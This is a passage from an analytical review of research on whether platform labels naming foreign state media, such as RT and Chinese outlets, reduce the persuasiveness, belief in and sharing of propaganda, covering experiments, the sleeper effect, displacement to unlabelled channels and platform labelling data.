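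Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give several reasons why people correct too little. They anchor on the figure they have heard and don't move far enough away from it. They are also unsure how much a payment distorts advice, so they may not correct for it at all. Some take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. In the port example, a reader who had moved to 70% before noticing the label ought to drop back to 52%. A reader who adjusts only halfway will end up at about 61%, and the post will keep more than half of its effect.

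Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow an adviser, but there is little reason to expect labels on political posts to have this effect. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers earned a prize if people picked the worse of two dice to roll. Without disclosure, 52% of people followed the bad advice. When the adviser had to disclose the prize, 81% followed it, although they trusted the advice less. They felt that refusing would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. This pressure weakened when people chose in private or when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure. Both conditions apply when a person scrolls alone past a platform's label.

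The finding that people correct too little is more relevant, but it is also disputed. Other experiments have found that disclosure works when people get feedback on past advice or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser had lied. In medicine, their main concern, doctors with conflicts of interest usually believe their own advice. Political content includes both cases. A reader who learns that the "Texan" is a Russian agent knows that someone lied, while a creator who accepted a free tour of Chinese cities may sincerely praise them. If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure should reduce the persuasiveness of fake accounts more than that of sincere influencers.

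Comparing sources helps people correct for bias, but only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that when people had only advice from someone with a conflict of interest, they took it almost at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. Even then, disclosure seemed to work only if people received both pieces of advice at once, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. People on social media seldom see a Norland broadcast next to an independent estimate of port jobs.

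### When people forget the source first

A label might make a message less persuasive at first but have no effect a month later. During the Second World War, researchers showed American soldiers an Army propaganda film and found that it had a larger effect on opinion after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the sleeper effect. One explanation was that the soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda, and later remembered its content but not their reason for doubting it.

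Hovland and Weiss tested this explanation by questioning their students again after four weeks. The net shift towards the articles' conclusions had fallen from 23 points to 12 for trusted sources and risen from 7 to 14 for distrusted ones. For the submarine article attributed to Pravda, it had risen from 0 to 14. Many students could still name the sources when asked, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that the effect of a distrusted source can fade once people stop thinking of Pravda when they think about atomic submarines, even if they still remember where the article came from.

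Kumkale and Albarracín examined 72 data sets on whether distrusted messages become more persuasive over time, mostly from university students, with an average delay of 18 days. People who had been given a reason to distrust the message did become more persuaded, by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. But people who had seen no message drifted by the same amount, so on average there was no real delayed rise in persuasion.

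An average rise of about 0.25 standard deviations appeared when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and were able and motivated to think about the arguments. When the only reason was a distrusted source, the average change was 0.02, close to zero. Rises were larger when a notice after the message said that it was wrong.

These conditions matter for label design. TikTok's state media label appears directly below the account name, where viewers can read it before they hear the video's arguments, and a label in that position is unlikely to produce a sleeper effect. The effect is more likely when a newspaper reveals a creator's secret government funding months after the videos appeared. By then viewers have already absorbed the arguments, and the reason for distrust may fade from memory sooner than the arguments do.

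The disclosure effect can also shrink without any delayed rise in persuasion, if the message without a named source loses some of its effect. In the same meta-analysis, people who read a message with no source named became less persuaded over time, by 0.11 standard deviations, while those with a reason for distrust became more persuaded, by 0.08. The gap between them narrowed by about 0.19, a rough figure because the two averages come from partly different experiments. Immediately after reading, people with a reason for distrust were 0.19 standard deviations more favourable to the message than people who had read nothing, so they had discounted the message without rejecting it.

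Advertising research shows a similar fading. *Source memory for advertisements* reports an experiment in which product claims labelled as advertising at first seemed much less credible than claims from a trustworthy tester, but the source mattered far less at a later test. The experiment measured credibility rather than persuasion. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the related problem of people who see a false story with a warning and later see it again without one, perhaps because a friend has sent it. Unless the label stays on every copy, including screenshots, these people have to rely on memory to identify the source.

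### Influence moves to unlabelled channels

The displacement view concerns the whole campaign. Suppose Norland's campaign reaches people 100 times and each exposure has one unit of influence. Platforms label 30 of these exposures, and the label cuts the influence of each labeled exposure by 20%. Total influence is 70 + (30 × 0.8) = 94, a fall of 6%.

Norland responds by moving half of the labelled exposures to an unlabelled channel, such as friendly influencers, which happens to be 1.2 times as persuasive. The total returns to 70 + (15 × 0.8) + (15 × 1.2) = 100, although anyone who tested the label on a single post would still find that it cut the post's effect by 20%.

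In general, if a share *s* of exposures carries a label that cuts their effect by *c*, and a fraction *m* of those exposures moves to a channel *r* times as persuasive as an unlabelled post was before, the proportional change in total influence is

*s* × [*m*(*r* − 1) − (1 − *m*)*c*].

If the new channel is as persuasive as the old one was without its label (*r* = 1), moving half the exposures still leaves a 3% fall. If it is 1.5 times as persuasive, Norland recovers the whole loss by moving just under 29% of exposures.

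The effect of labelling on a campaign depends as much on the share of exposures that carry a label as on the label's strength. In the EEAS count, overt channels made up about 10% of the channels that recurred most often in 2025. If they also accounted for 10% of a campaign's exposures, a label that cut their effect by 20% would reduce total influence by only 2%, before accounting for any shift to unlabelled channels. The real share of exposures could be much higher, since the count does not measure audiences. The calculation also leaves out implied authenticity, the inference that unlabelled content must be trustworthy because other content carries a label. That inference would make the unlabelled exposures more persuasive.

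Governments have reasons to prefer channels that don't look foreign. Taiwan prohibits Chinese state media from broadcasting, and Kao describes how Beijing has instead used its economic leverage over local media owners. Kao also suggests that pro-Beijing messages may seem more legitimate when they come from a familiar local outlet. A label gives a campaign a reason to switch channels but, unlike a ban, doesn't force it to.

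The main reply to the displacement view is that moving to undisclosed channels is expensive and reduces reach. Norland owns its broadcaster and can post there as often as it likes, but it has to find influencers, pay them, and trust them to keep quiet. RT's alleged payments to the Tennessee company come to about 60 cents per YouTube view, though counting views on other platforms would lower that figure. The operation also ended in indictments.

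If the same money lets Norland keep only half of the audience it moves, the 15 exposures become 7.5, and total influence is 70 + 12 + (7.5 × 1.2) = 91. Norland would have done better to stay and accept the label. In this example, moving helps only if Norland keeps more than two thirds of the audience, because an exposure adds 0.8 to total influence with the label and 1.2 in the new channel. An operator who can judge this correctly will move only when it helps, so displacement will either reduce the 6% fall or leave it unchanged.

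In the TikTok data, pro-China influencers' videos were more likely than state media's to reach a large audience, so reach need not fall. But many of those creators may have no link to Beijing, and a government can't simply buy their audiences. Disclosure rules may also deter people from taking part. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on public disclosure in areas such as health and safety, which found that disclosure, when it helps, usually does so by changing the behaviour of the people who must disclose. A creator who would have to post "paid by Norland" under every video may refuse the money. But if regulators can't find creators who take the money secretly, the rules will mainly deter those who would have obeyed them.

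### Where the views part

The displacement view relies partly on the discounting view. If labels don't weaken messages, an operator has little reason to avoid them, unless platforms also show labelled posts to fewer people. The message view and the discounting view can also both be right about different content, such as a detailed argument and a bare assertion. The disagreement therefore comes down to questions that evidence can answer:

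1. How much does a label change what people believe about the source? Discounting requires that they notice it, understand it and didn't already know. It also predicts a larger effect on a disguised account than on a famous broadcaster.
2. When people trust a source less, do they also agree less with its message? If trust falls and opinion stays put, the message view gains support.
3. Do checkable arguments and vivid images survive disclosure better than unsupported claims do?
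4. Does a labelled message merely lose its effect, or does it cause a backlash? Only a backlash requires anger, hostility or a belief that the source prefers falsehoods.
5. Do people take "AI-generated" as information about accuracy, about motive, or about neither?
6. Is the gap between labelled and unlabelled messages still there weeks later?
7. What share of a campaign's exposures can platforms label, and how much audience does an operator lose by moving the rest of its effort elsewhere?

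## Does naming a foreign state weaken its message?

Several experiments have shown people the same message with and without revealing its source, and the results conflict. Americans were less inclined to believe or like memes about US politics once they learned a foreign government had produced them. RT's material on foreign affairs persuaded Americans even when they knew it came from RT. Labels on tweets from Chinese state media barely changed how accurate the tweets seemed. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, including the data in papers published in 2025 and 2026.

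### Exposing covert memes

*Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* reports an experiment from October 2020, less than two weeks before the US presidential election. The researchers recruited 1,483 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each of them a meme based on real disinformation and attributed to an invented user. Democrats saw a meme that accused Republicans of suppressing votes, while Republicans saw one that accused Democrats of voter fraud. The meme looked like a tweet or a Facebook post, depending on which platform the person preferred.

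Some participants, chosen at random, saw the meme alone. Others saw it with an alert, which had a conspicuous warning symbol and text identifying the account as either a "Russian government" or a "foreign government" account, depending on their group. The table shows how each alert changed the estimated probability that a participant would call the meme's claim truthful (ns = not significant).

| Participants | "Foreign government" alert | "Russian government" alert |
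|---|---|---|
| Democrats on Twitter | −26.4% | −23.2% |
| Republicans on Twitter | −16.8% | −8.3% |
| Democrats on Facebook | ns | −18.6% |
| Republicans on Facebook | ns | ns |

These reductions are large, but the groups were small. The 1,483 participants were split into twelve groups of about 124, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 12 percentage points. This makes the smallest reduction, 8.3%, the least certain, and the contrast between Republicans on Twitter and Republicans on Facebook could be partly chance. That contrast may also reflect differences in age or social media use, because participants chose their own platform. The experiment also cannot show that Democrats respond to alerts more than Republicans do, because the two parties judged different claims.

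On Twitter, the alert that named no country worked at least as well as the one that named Russia. That fits the idea that the alerts worked by exposing a deception. If they had worked through dislike of Russia, the alert naming Russia would have been stronger. Democrats on Facebook, however, responded only when the alert named Russia.

The alerts did not always affect belief and sharing in the same way. Twitter users of both parties mostly said they would be less likely to like or retweet a meme with an alert. On Facebook, neither alert changed users' willingness to like or share, even among the Democrats who had stopped believing the claim. The experiment does not show whether the memes persuaded anyone, because every participant saw a meme and the researchers did not ask for opinions on voting rules or candidates.

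RAND's *Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* (2020) describes a randomised trial that used real Russian memes. ScienceAlert reports that more than 1,500 Facebook users from both sides of politics rated the memes with the source hidden and with it labelled. The label made some groups, which RAND defined by their news habits, less willing to "like" the memes. IREX, whose media literacy material RAND also tested, describes the people who responded to the label as partisans and says it also made them less likely to share the memes. IREX also reports 8% to 17% fewer likes among partisans, but this was the effect of a short media literacy video, not the label.

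### RT with and without a notice

Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested the notice that YouTube put under RT's videos: "RT is funded in whole or in part by the Russian government." They ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with four groups. One group watched an RT video without the notice, and another watched it on YouTube with the notice underneath. A third group saw the same words on the screen itself for ten seconds before and after the video. The control group watched a video about birdwatching.

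In April 2020, 580 people took part. The RT video dismissed the evidence that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. When shown without a notice, it made Democrats less likely to believe the interference had happened or to think it significant. It did not change the views of Republicans, few of whom believed in the interference to begin with. In July, 1,275 people took part, and the video accused elite media of inventing stories about Russian interference in the 2020 election. When shown without a notice, it lowered trust in "news outlets like CNN and NBC" by 5% compared with the birdwatching video.

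Nassetta and Gross report that the notice protected viewers only in the July experiment. With YouTube's notice under the video, trust fell by less, and the fall was no longer significant (*p* = 0.08). With the notice on the screen, trust was indistinguishable from the control group's. But these tests compare each group with the control group, not viewers who saw a notice with those who didn't, and a very small change in the estimate can turn a significant result into *p* = 0.08. The on-screen notice gives better evidence, partly because those viewers watched inside the survey, as the group without a notice did, while the group with YouTube's own notice had to go to YouTube, where they also saw recommended videos.

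Two other studies of RT found that it persuades people who know where it comes from. In *Demonizing the enemy*, Fisher (2020) gave Americans an RT article about human rights violations by the Ukrainian government. Some learned who had published it, and some learned about the network's intentions. The article lowered readers' opinion of Ukraine whether or not they knew the source, and Fisher concluded that making people aware of foreign propaganda does not weaken it. The study appeared two years before Russia's full-scale invasion, and Americans might now react differently to Russian criticism of Ukraine.

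Carter and Carter (2021), in *Questioning More*, found that exposure to RT raised Americans' support for the US withdrawing from its role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect appeared in both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT. It could still have shrunk, for example from 15 points to 10, which would be a disclosure effect of −5 points. The study is therefore strong evidence that disclosure does not neutralise RT, but weaker evidence that disclosure has no effect.

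Peterson and Allamong (2022) included RT among the "unknown" outlets they tested in *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*. In two surveys of 6,042 and 5,068 Americans, they attributed the same article to either RT or USA Today. Participants saw the source named on a separate page before the article, and the outlet's logo stayed visible while they read. An article about cyberattacks raised concern about them by 0.08 standard deviations under USA Today's name and by 0.07 under RT's. An article about political gridlock raised pessimism about American politics by 0.04 standard deviations under USA Today's name and by 0.05 under RT's, but neither effect was statistically significant.

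RT's name apparently didn't make the articles less persuasive, but they weren't very persuasive to begin with. Averaging the two comparisons gives a difference of about zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.04. The average effect under USA Today's name was only about 0.06, so RT's name could have removed more than half of it without the experiments detecting the change.

The comparison also differs from a test of disclosure in two ways. The alternative to RT was a well-known newspaper, not an article with no source, and participants saw only the outlet's name and logo, without a notice about Russian funding. Across the five experiments in the two surveys, only 21% of participants had heard of the lesser-known outlets, so many probably didn't connect "RT" with Russia. Peterson and Allamong attribute their results to people's generous view of outlets they don't know. On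 a trust scale from 0 to 1, participants gave the unfamiliar outlets an average of 0.44, compared with 0.51 for the familiar ones.

An unfamiliar name did make people less likely to read the article at all. When participants could choose between Fox News, the Huffington Post, USA Today, the New York Times and RT, only 3% chose RT. But the RT articles also changed the opinions of the other 97% when the researchers assigned them to read one. People's preference for other outlets therefore gives them little protection on a feed that chooses articles for them.

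### Tags on Chinese state media

*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) tested the tags that Twitter was using in May 2022 and dropped in April 2023. The researchers showed 2,555 Americans sixteen tweets, six of them attributed to Global Times, a Chinese state outlet with a neutral name. About 13% of participants said they had heard of it, only slightly more than said the same of an outlet the researchers had invented. Depending on the group, small grey text under the Global Times name read "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or "State-affiliated media". Another group saw fact-check labels on false tweets, and the control group saw no tags.

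Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 4. Without a tag, the false Global Times tweets averaged 1.92, and the China tag raised this by a statistically insignificant 0.04. The confidence interval runs from −0.035 to 0.109, so the tag lowered perceived accuracy by very little, if at all. A fact-check label on the same tweets lowered it by 0.19. The China tag also did not measurably change the perceived accuracy of true tweets or trust in Global Times.

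This result is precise, but most participants could not recall seeing the tag. It reflects the effect of Twitter's design, which may differ from how people would respond if they knew that the Chinese government was behind a tweet. Participants also rated the false tweets "not very accurate" even without a label, which left limited room for ratings to fall, although the fact-check label still lowered them.

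Tao and Horiuchi found a similar result in an unpublished 2023 manuscript, according to Betzer and colleagues. Labels naming an authoritarian country's state media did not change how accurate posts seemed, but labels naming a democratic country's state media made posts seem more accurate, which suggests that a state media label can work as an endorsement.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people were asked about | How they learned the source | Result of naming it |
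|---|---|---|---|
| *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* | Truth of a claim, sharing | Warning symbol beside a meme | Less belief in five of eight comparisons |
| RAND | Liking, sharing | Label on a meme | Fewer likes among some groups |
| Nassetta and Gross | Trust in mainstream media | Notice under or on a video | Smaller effect, clearest with the on-screen notice |
| Fisher | Opinion of Ukraine | Information about RT | No reduction found |
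| Carter and Carter | US role in the world | Statement about RT's funding | Effect persisted |
| Peterson and Allamong | Cyberattacks, gridlock | RT's name and logo | No difference from USA Today |
| Betzer and colleagues | Accuracy of tweets | Small grey text | No reduction found |

One possible explanation is that disclosure affects belief and sharing more than opinion. That would fit both the two experiments in which people believed, liked or shared memes less and the three studies in which RT's articles or broadcasts changed opinions despite a named source. Readers can judge an article by its details, but they have little except the source to go on when a claim is unsupported. People also risk embarrassment when they share, because few want their friends to see them passing on Russian propaganda.

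*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (Liang, Zhu and Li, 2023) reported a similar effect on the real Twitter. It compared 49,126 tweets by 30 Chinese media accounts from before and after Twitter began labelling state media, and concluded that the labels reduced sharing. However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of other changes around the same time, including changes in how widely Twitter recommended those accounts. Betzer and colleagues found that similar tags did not reduce belief. If most users overlook the tags, as they did in the later experiment, the tags alone are also unlikely to have cut sharing by much.

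The type of outcome explains only part of the disagreement, because two sets of results don't fit. In Nassetta and Gross's study, a prominent notice apparently protected trust in CNN, which is an opinion. The tweet studies measured belief and found no reduction.

The prominence of the label explains the second exception. Betzer and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found larger effects because they used more prominent labels. But prominence can't explain why RT persuaded people who knew the source. Peterson and Allamong named the source on a separate page, and across their experiments 74% of those tested could name it afterwards. Carter and Carter told people who finances RT.

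The amount of argument in the message may matter more. A meme is usually a bare assertion, and the July video in Nassetta and Gross's experiment relied heavily on insinuation, with lines such as "they are elite – you are not". Fisher's participants read an article about specific violations. The message view predicts this pattern. But none of these experiments compared an article with a meme on the same subject, and the studies with articles also dealt with different topics.

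The topic of the content is an alternative explanation. Carter and Carter argue that foreign propaganda changes beliefs about foreign affairs more easily than beliefs about conditions at home, and in their study RT had no effect on views of domestic politics. Americans have direct experience of their own country, and most have a party to follow. They know less about Ukraine, so a reader who learns that an article about it comes from RT may become suspicious but have no other information to replace what it says. By contrast, most Americans in 2020 had heard about Russian interference in elections for four years, and the word "Russian" beside a meme about voting would have reminded them of it.

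The effect of disclosure may also depend on whether it reveals an obvious motive. Russia has an interest in denying its own interference, so a notice about Russian funding bears directly on the July video's claim. But Russia also had an obvious interest in discrediting Ukraine, with which it had been in conflict since 2014, and knowing the source did not protect Fisher's readers. They may have known too little about the conflict to see the motive, but Fisher told some participants about the network's intentions, which should have helped.

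### Hostility towards the country

If labels work through dislike of the country named, a "China" tag should have a larger effect than a "Serbia" tag. At the start of Betzer and colleagues' survey, only 19% of participants reported a favourable opinion of China, compared with 41% for Serbia. Yet the two tags produced almost identical ratings, and feelings towards the country made no detectable difference. This is a weak test because few people noticed the tags. Betzer and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook by Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, which found that labels reduced engagement when users noticed them, and did so more for a country that people viewed negatively.

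The same label can also affect people in opposite ways. Among the third of Betzer and colleagues' participants who reported at least moderate confidence in state-affiliated media, the China tag raised the perceived accuracy of false tweets by 0.12 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it offers one reason an average effect near zero can hide real reactions.

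Hostility can change a message's effect even without a label. Kao paid Taiwanese voters to read political news from the China Times group for two weeks before the January 2020 election. The group's owner has large business interests in China, and Beijing favoured the opposition candidate, Han Kuo-yu. Among the 738 people whose votes could be compared, the net shift towards Han was 12 percentage points larger for those who read the political news than for others. More than half of the original participants had dropped out, and if the news had no effect on the dropouts, the figure falls to 5 points.

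Voters who were already sceptical of China did not move towards Han, and their attitudes towards China worsened. They were more likely than China-friendly readers to feel that the articles were trying to manipulate or pressure them. Kao also gave some participants entertainment news from the same outlet, and the two groups reacted alike to it. The sceptics were therefore reacting to political content they disagreed with, from an outlet many of them distrusted, and not to the name alone.

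Kao did not vary what participants knew about the outlet, but the results suggest whom a label would influence. Sceptics tended to agree that the China Times group was "red media", a Taiwanese term for outlets that follow Beijing's line. China-friendly participants scored almost a full point lower on a five-point agreement scale. Sceptics would therefore learn little from a "Beijing-backed" label, while China-friendly readers, whom the articles did persuade, might reject it. The label could have the most effect on voters without a party, about 40% of the electorate, if they had not yet formed a view of the outlet.

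### When open state media persuade

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* is the best evidence that a government does not always damage its own cause by speaking openly, although the backlash against Chinese state media on TikTok might suggest that it does. The team collected messages that the Chinese and American governments aimed at foreign audiences and showed real examples to people in 19 countries. In The Diplomat (2024), a team member wrote that the experiment took place in 2022 and that the countries included Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Colombia and Egypt.

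A representative set of Chinese messages strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. According to the 2022 version of *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, the share of people who considered China's political system superior to America's rose from 16% to 54%. When people saw messages from both governments, the American ones were less persuasive.

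A rise of 38 points is far larger than anything in the RT studies. It probably overstates what would happen outside a survey, where people see such messages among many others and rarely have to compare political systems straight afterwards. The study also can't measure the effect of disclosure, because the researchers did not test the same messages with their origin hidden, and the messages might have persuaded even more people that way. The result does show that if people discounted the messages because of their source, the discounting was far from complete.

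The TikTok experiment's results pointed in the opposite direction, and several differences could explain this. Its audience was entirely American, and some of its state media videos criticised the United States, while the messages in the 19-country experiment promoted growth and competence. The experiments also asked different questions, and someone can conclude that China's system gets railways built and still dislike China. Both experiments named the source openly, so naming it cannot by itself explain why one found persuasion and the other found backlash.

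Audiences also differ in how they respond to a source they recognise. *How Propaganda Techniques Leverage Their Advantages*, a study of Chinese propaganda aimed at foreigners, found that the persuasive effect of perceived credibility differed between Americans and South Koreans. Kao expects China's campaigns to succeed more in regions where opinion of China is better, such as Latin America and Africa, and less as opinion of China declines elsewhere. Almost all of the experiments that vary the label use American samples. If Kao is right, the American results may exaggerate how much naming the Chinese state would weaken a message in Bogotá or Cairo.

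## Do people notice and understand labels on state media?

A state media label on a CGTN video can influence viewers only if the platform applies it and they notice it and take it to mean something about the video. So many accounts go unlabeled, and so many viewers don't notice or understand the label, that labeling could have almost no average effect even if everyone who understood the label discounted the message.

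### Which accounts get a label

Google was the first company to publish a policy on labelling state media, followed later by Facebook and Twitter, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *Inconsistencies in State-Controlled Media Labeling*. Experts had urged the platforms to use the US register of foreign agents to decide whom to label, but each platform wrote its own rules. Facebook (2020) consulted more than 65 experts and decided that government funding alone was not enough to justify a label.

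| Platform | Labels since | Test | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | February 2018 | Government or public funding | Under the video |
| Facebook | June 2020 | Editorial control | On posts, adverts and the page's transparency tab |
| Twitter (now X) | August 2020 to April 2023 | Editorial control | In small grey text under the account name |
| TikTok | 2022 | Editorial control | Below the account name and on the outlet's profile |

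X has had no state media labels since April 2023. Meta (Facebook, Instagram and Threads), TikTok and YouTube do not appear to have withdrawn theirs as of December 2026. Tech.co's *Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp Issue Ban on Russian State Media* reports that Meta banned RT and the Russian media group Rossiya Segodnya, so RT no longer has a label on Meta's platforms.

Platforms that have labelling policies do not always apply them. *Look Who's Watching* (Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini, 2023) reports that Twitter labelled only Russian and Chinese outlets, although it had announced that it would label outlets from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found a government label on only 14% of Chinese diplomats' Twitter accounts. Accountable Tech's *As Global Elections Near, Meta's Social Media Platforms Are Failing to Label* (2024) found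 inconsistent labelling on Facebook and Instagram too. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, an account called "China Says" that belongs to the Chinese cabinet's information office had no state media label and took out 109 adverts on X in less than a year.

Whether a video has a label can also depend on the viewer's country. YouTube at first showed its notices only in the United States and later extended them to 21 more countries. TikTok publishes a list of the countries where users see its label, which BusinessNow.mt reproduced when Malta was added.

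### Seeing the label

*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, the 2022 experiment with Global Times tweets, also tested whether participants had seen Twitter's tags. After rating the tweets, they reported which kinds of label they had seen.

| Group | Recalled only a state media tag | Recalled only a fact-check label |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| "China state-affiliated media" | 14.6% | 15.4% |
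| "Serbia state-affiliated media" | 31.3% | 1.7% |
| "State-affiliated media" | 25.2% | 0.9% |
| Fact-check labels | 3.6% | 52.1% |

The China figure is the least reliable, because one tweet in that group mistakenly had a fact-check label and another was missing its tag. But participants in the other two groups did not do much better than guessing. In the group that saw no labels, 11% said they remembered a state media tag. Subtracting those 11 points from the Serbian and generic figures leaves 14% to 20% of participants who probably noticed the tag.

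The design of the tags is a likelier reason for this than inattention, since 84% of participants in the same survey could pick out a tweet they had seen from a list. Twitter's fact-check label was larger, blue and directly under the tweet, where readers look next, while the state media tag was grey and looked like part of the account's details.

The recall figures also help to interpret the tag's lack of effect. Across the three tagged groups, the tags raised the perceived accuracy of false tweets by 0.03 on a four-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.09. Suppose that between 14% and 20% of people noticed the tag and that it affected nobody else. The lower end of the interval then allows a fall of 0.14 to 0.20 points among those who noticed. By the same reasoning, the fact-check label's average effect of −0.19, spread over the half of participants who noticed it, implies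 a fall of about 0.4 among them. So the state media tag probably had less effect than a fact-check even on the people who saw it, though it may have had some. (Recall is an imperfect measure, since a person can notice a tag, take it into account and forget it a minute later.)

Even a more visible notice may not inform many people. Betzer and colleagues point out that in Nassetta and Gross's experiments with RT videos, 51% of those who saw a notice about Russian funding could say that RT was state-funded, compared with just over 40% of those who saw no notice. The notice therefore informed about one viewer in ten.

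Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski (2023), in *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, found that Facebook's "state-controlled media" label reduced engagement with posts when users noticed it and it named a country they viewed negatively. They ran two randomised online experiments asking people how likely they were to engage with posts, and analysed real engagement on Facebook before and after the label appeared in June 2020. Training people to look for the label increased the number who noticed it.

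People who spot a label unprompted may be warier than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups could overstate the label's effect. Training can help researchers avoid this problem because they can decide who receives it. It is less promising as a policy because a platform can't easily train hundreds of millions of users, whereas it can make a label bigger without requiring any effort from them.

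### What readers take "state media" to mean

Moravec and colleagues also report that the label may increase engagement with posts from a country people like, such as Canada. This fits Tao and Horiuchi's finding that posts seemed more accurate to readers when labeled as coming from a democracy's state media. Readers evidently interpret the words "state-controlled media" in light of what they think of the state, rather than taking the words themselves as a warning.

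Many readers also trust state media. Before they saw any tweets, 33% of Betzer and colleagues' participants said they had a moderate amount or a great deal of trust in "state-affiliated media", 44% had not very much and 23% had none. Among the most trusting third, the China tag seemed to make false tweets more believable, by 0.12 points. That effect is hard to reconcile with the recall data. If only a fifth of these people noticed the tag, those who did must have raised their ratings by about 0.6 points, which is more than the fact-check label lowered them. People may have been influenced by tags they could not later recall, but it is more likely that part of the 0.12 is chance, because the comparison was unplanned.

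Trusting "state media" can be reasonable, because the term covers very different organisations. Dragomir (2026), in *Independent by Exception*, counted 588 state and public media organisations in 168 jurisdictions. Of these, 95 were editorially independent, including the US public broadcaster PBS. Governments, ruling parties or state-linked interests controlled or had captured the other 493. An American who thinks of PBS on seeing China's Global Times labelled "state-affiliated" has understood the words reasonably well but drawn the wrong conclusion about Global Times.

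CPJ's *Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media* (2020) describes how hard it is to tell propaganda from public service news when independent outlets receive government money. The platforms knew about this problem from the start, and Twitter's original policy exempted the BBC and the US radio network NPR. But in April 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership, Twitter labelled NPR "state-affiliated media", and NPR stopped using the platform.

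A label can mislead readers even when the outlet meets the definition. All Chinese media must have a state sponsor, so Twitter gave the same tag to the Communist Party's People's Daily and to Caixin, a commercial magazine known for its investigations. In March 2020 Caixin questioned the official Covid-19 death toll in Wuhan. A careful reader should give extra weight to a Chinese outlet that contradicts the Chinese government, but can't use the tag to tell Caixin from the People's Daily. Fang Kecheng, a journalism scholar interviewed by the China Media Project, suggested linking the label to a website with details about each outlet. That would help the few readers who click. A longer label would inform more people than a link, but fewer might read it than a short label.

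### Twitter's labels and its algorithm

In an experiment, researchers can show people the same tweet with and without a label, but they can't reproduce months of ordinary use. Evidence from live platforms does cover long periods and real choices, though it is hard to isolate a label's effect because platforms rarely change only one thing at a time.

Twitter's labels, introduced in August 2020, are the best-studied case. Liang and colleagues found that sharing of tweets from Chinese media fell immediately after the labels appeared and stayed lower in the long term, particularly for political content. The China Media Project compared 33 Chinese accounts in the 50 days before labelling and the 50 days after. Likes and shares per tweet fell by more than 20% for each of the three largest accounts (CGTN, the Xinhua news agency and the People's Daily), and tweets from Global Times got 31% fewer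 likes.

But on the same day, Twitter stopped recommending the labelled accounts, and a search for "china daily" no longer showed the newspaper's official account at the top of the results. Tweets that fewer people see will get fewer likes, whatever readers think of the label. A week later Hu Xijin, then editor-in-chief of Global Times, complained that his own newly labelled account was no longer growing as it had before and that Twitter would "eventually choke" it. Either the label or the end of recommendations could have caused the slower growth he described.

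One exception suggests that the label alone did not strongly deter users. iPanda, an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV that posts almost entirely about pandas, had the same "China state-affiliated media" label, yet its likes and retweets both rose by more than 50%. Twitter confirmed that the account had not advertised during the period. One account is weak evidence, since a single popular video can greatly change its average, but the contrast matches Liang and colleagues' finding that political content lost the most.

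In March 2022, Twitter introduced warnings that were far harder to overlook than grey text. According to the China Media Project, tweets that linked to Chinese state outlets' websites got an orange warning sign and a box headed "Stay informed", and anyone who tried to like or retweet them first saw a prompt to find out more. Twitter again stopped recommending the tweets at the same time, so a fall in engagement would have been just as hard to attribute to the warnings.

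The removal of the labels in 2023 came closer to separating the two causes, because Twitter reversed its policies at different times. DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023) reconstructed the sequence from 42 accounts belonging to RT, CGTN and Iran's PressTV:

- Around 29 March, many of the accounts began to gain followers after months of decline or stagnation.
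- On 6 April, Twitter deleted from its rules the promise not to recommend or amplify state media.
- On 20 and 21 April, the labels disappeared.

The accounts started to grow about three weeks before Twitter removed their "state-affiliated" labels. Outlets from three countries began growing at the same time, which points to a change in Twitter's algorithm. Twitter's recommendations evidently had a large effect on their audience. DFRLab could not explain why some accounts, such as CGTN's main one, kept losing followers throughout.

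NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023), from a company that rates the reliability of news sites, is the usual source for the claim that removing the labels helped propaganda. It found that likes and reposts for twelve Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts rose by 70%, from 2.93 million in the 90 days before the removal to 4.98 million in the 90 days after. But Twitter seems to have been recommending the accounts again for about three weeks of the first 90 days, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise, if any, came from removing the labels. DFRLab's data can't show this either, because they end on 19 April, just before the labels were removed.

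### Comments under YouTube videos

YouTube introduced its funding notices on 2 February 2018 and did not announce that it would also stop recommending the channels. Bradshaw and colleagues compared videos that five state-funded channels uploaded in the three days before that date with those uploaded in the three days after. They took the most discussed videos, 88 in all, and classified 8,071 comments as supportive, critical or neutral.

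Likes per view fell on all five channels, but the researchers report a statistically significant fall only for RT, from 18.4 to 7.1 likes per thousand views. Even this result is less certain than it looks, because the reported test statistic of −1.99 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.05 or higher, not the reported 0.006.

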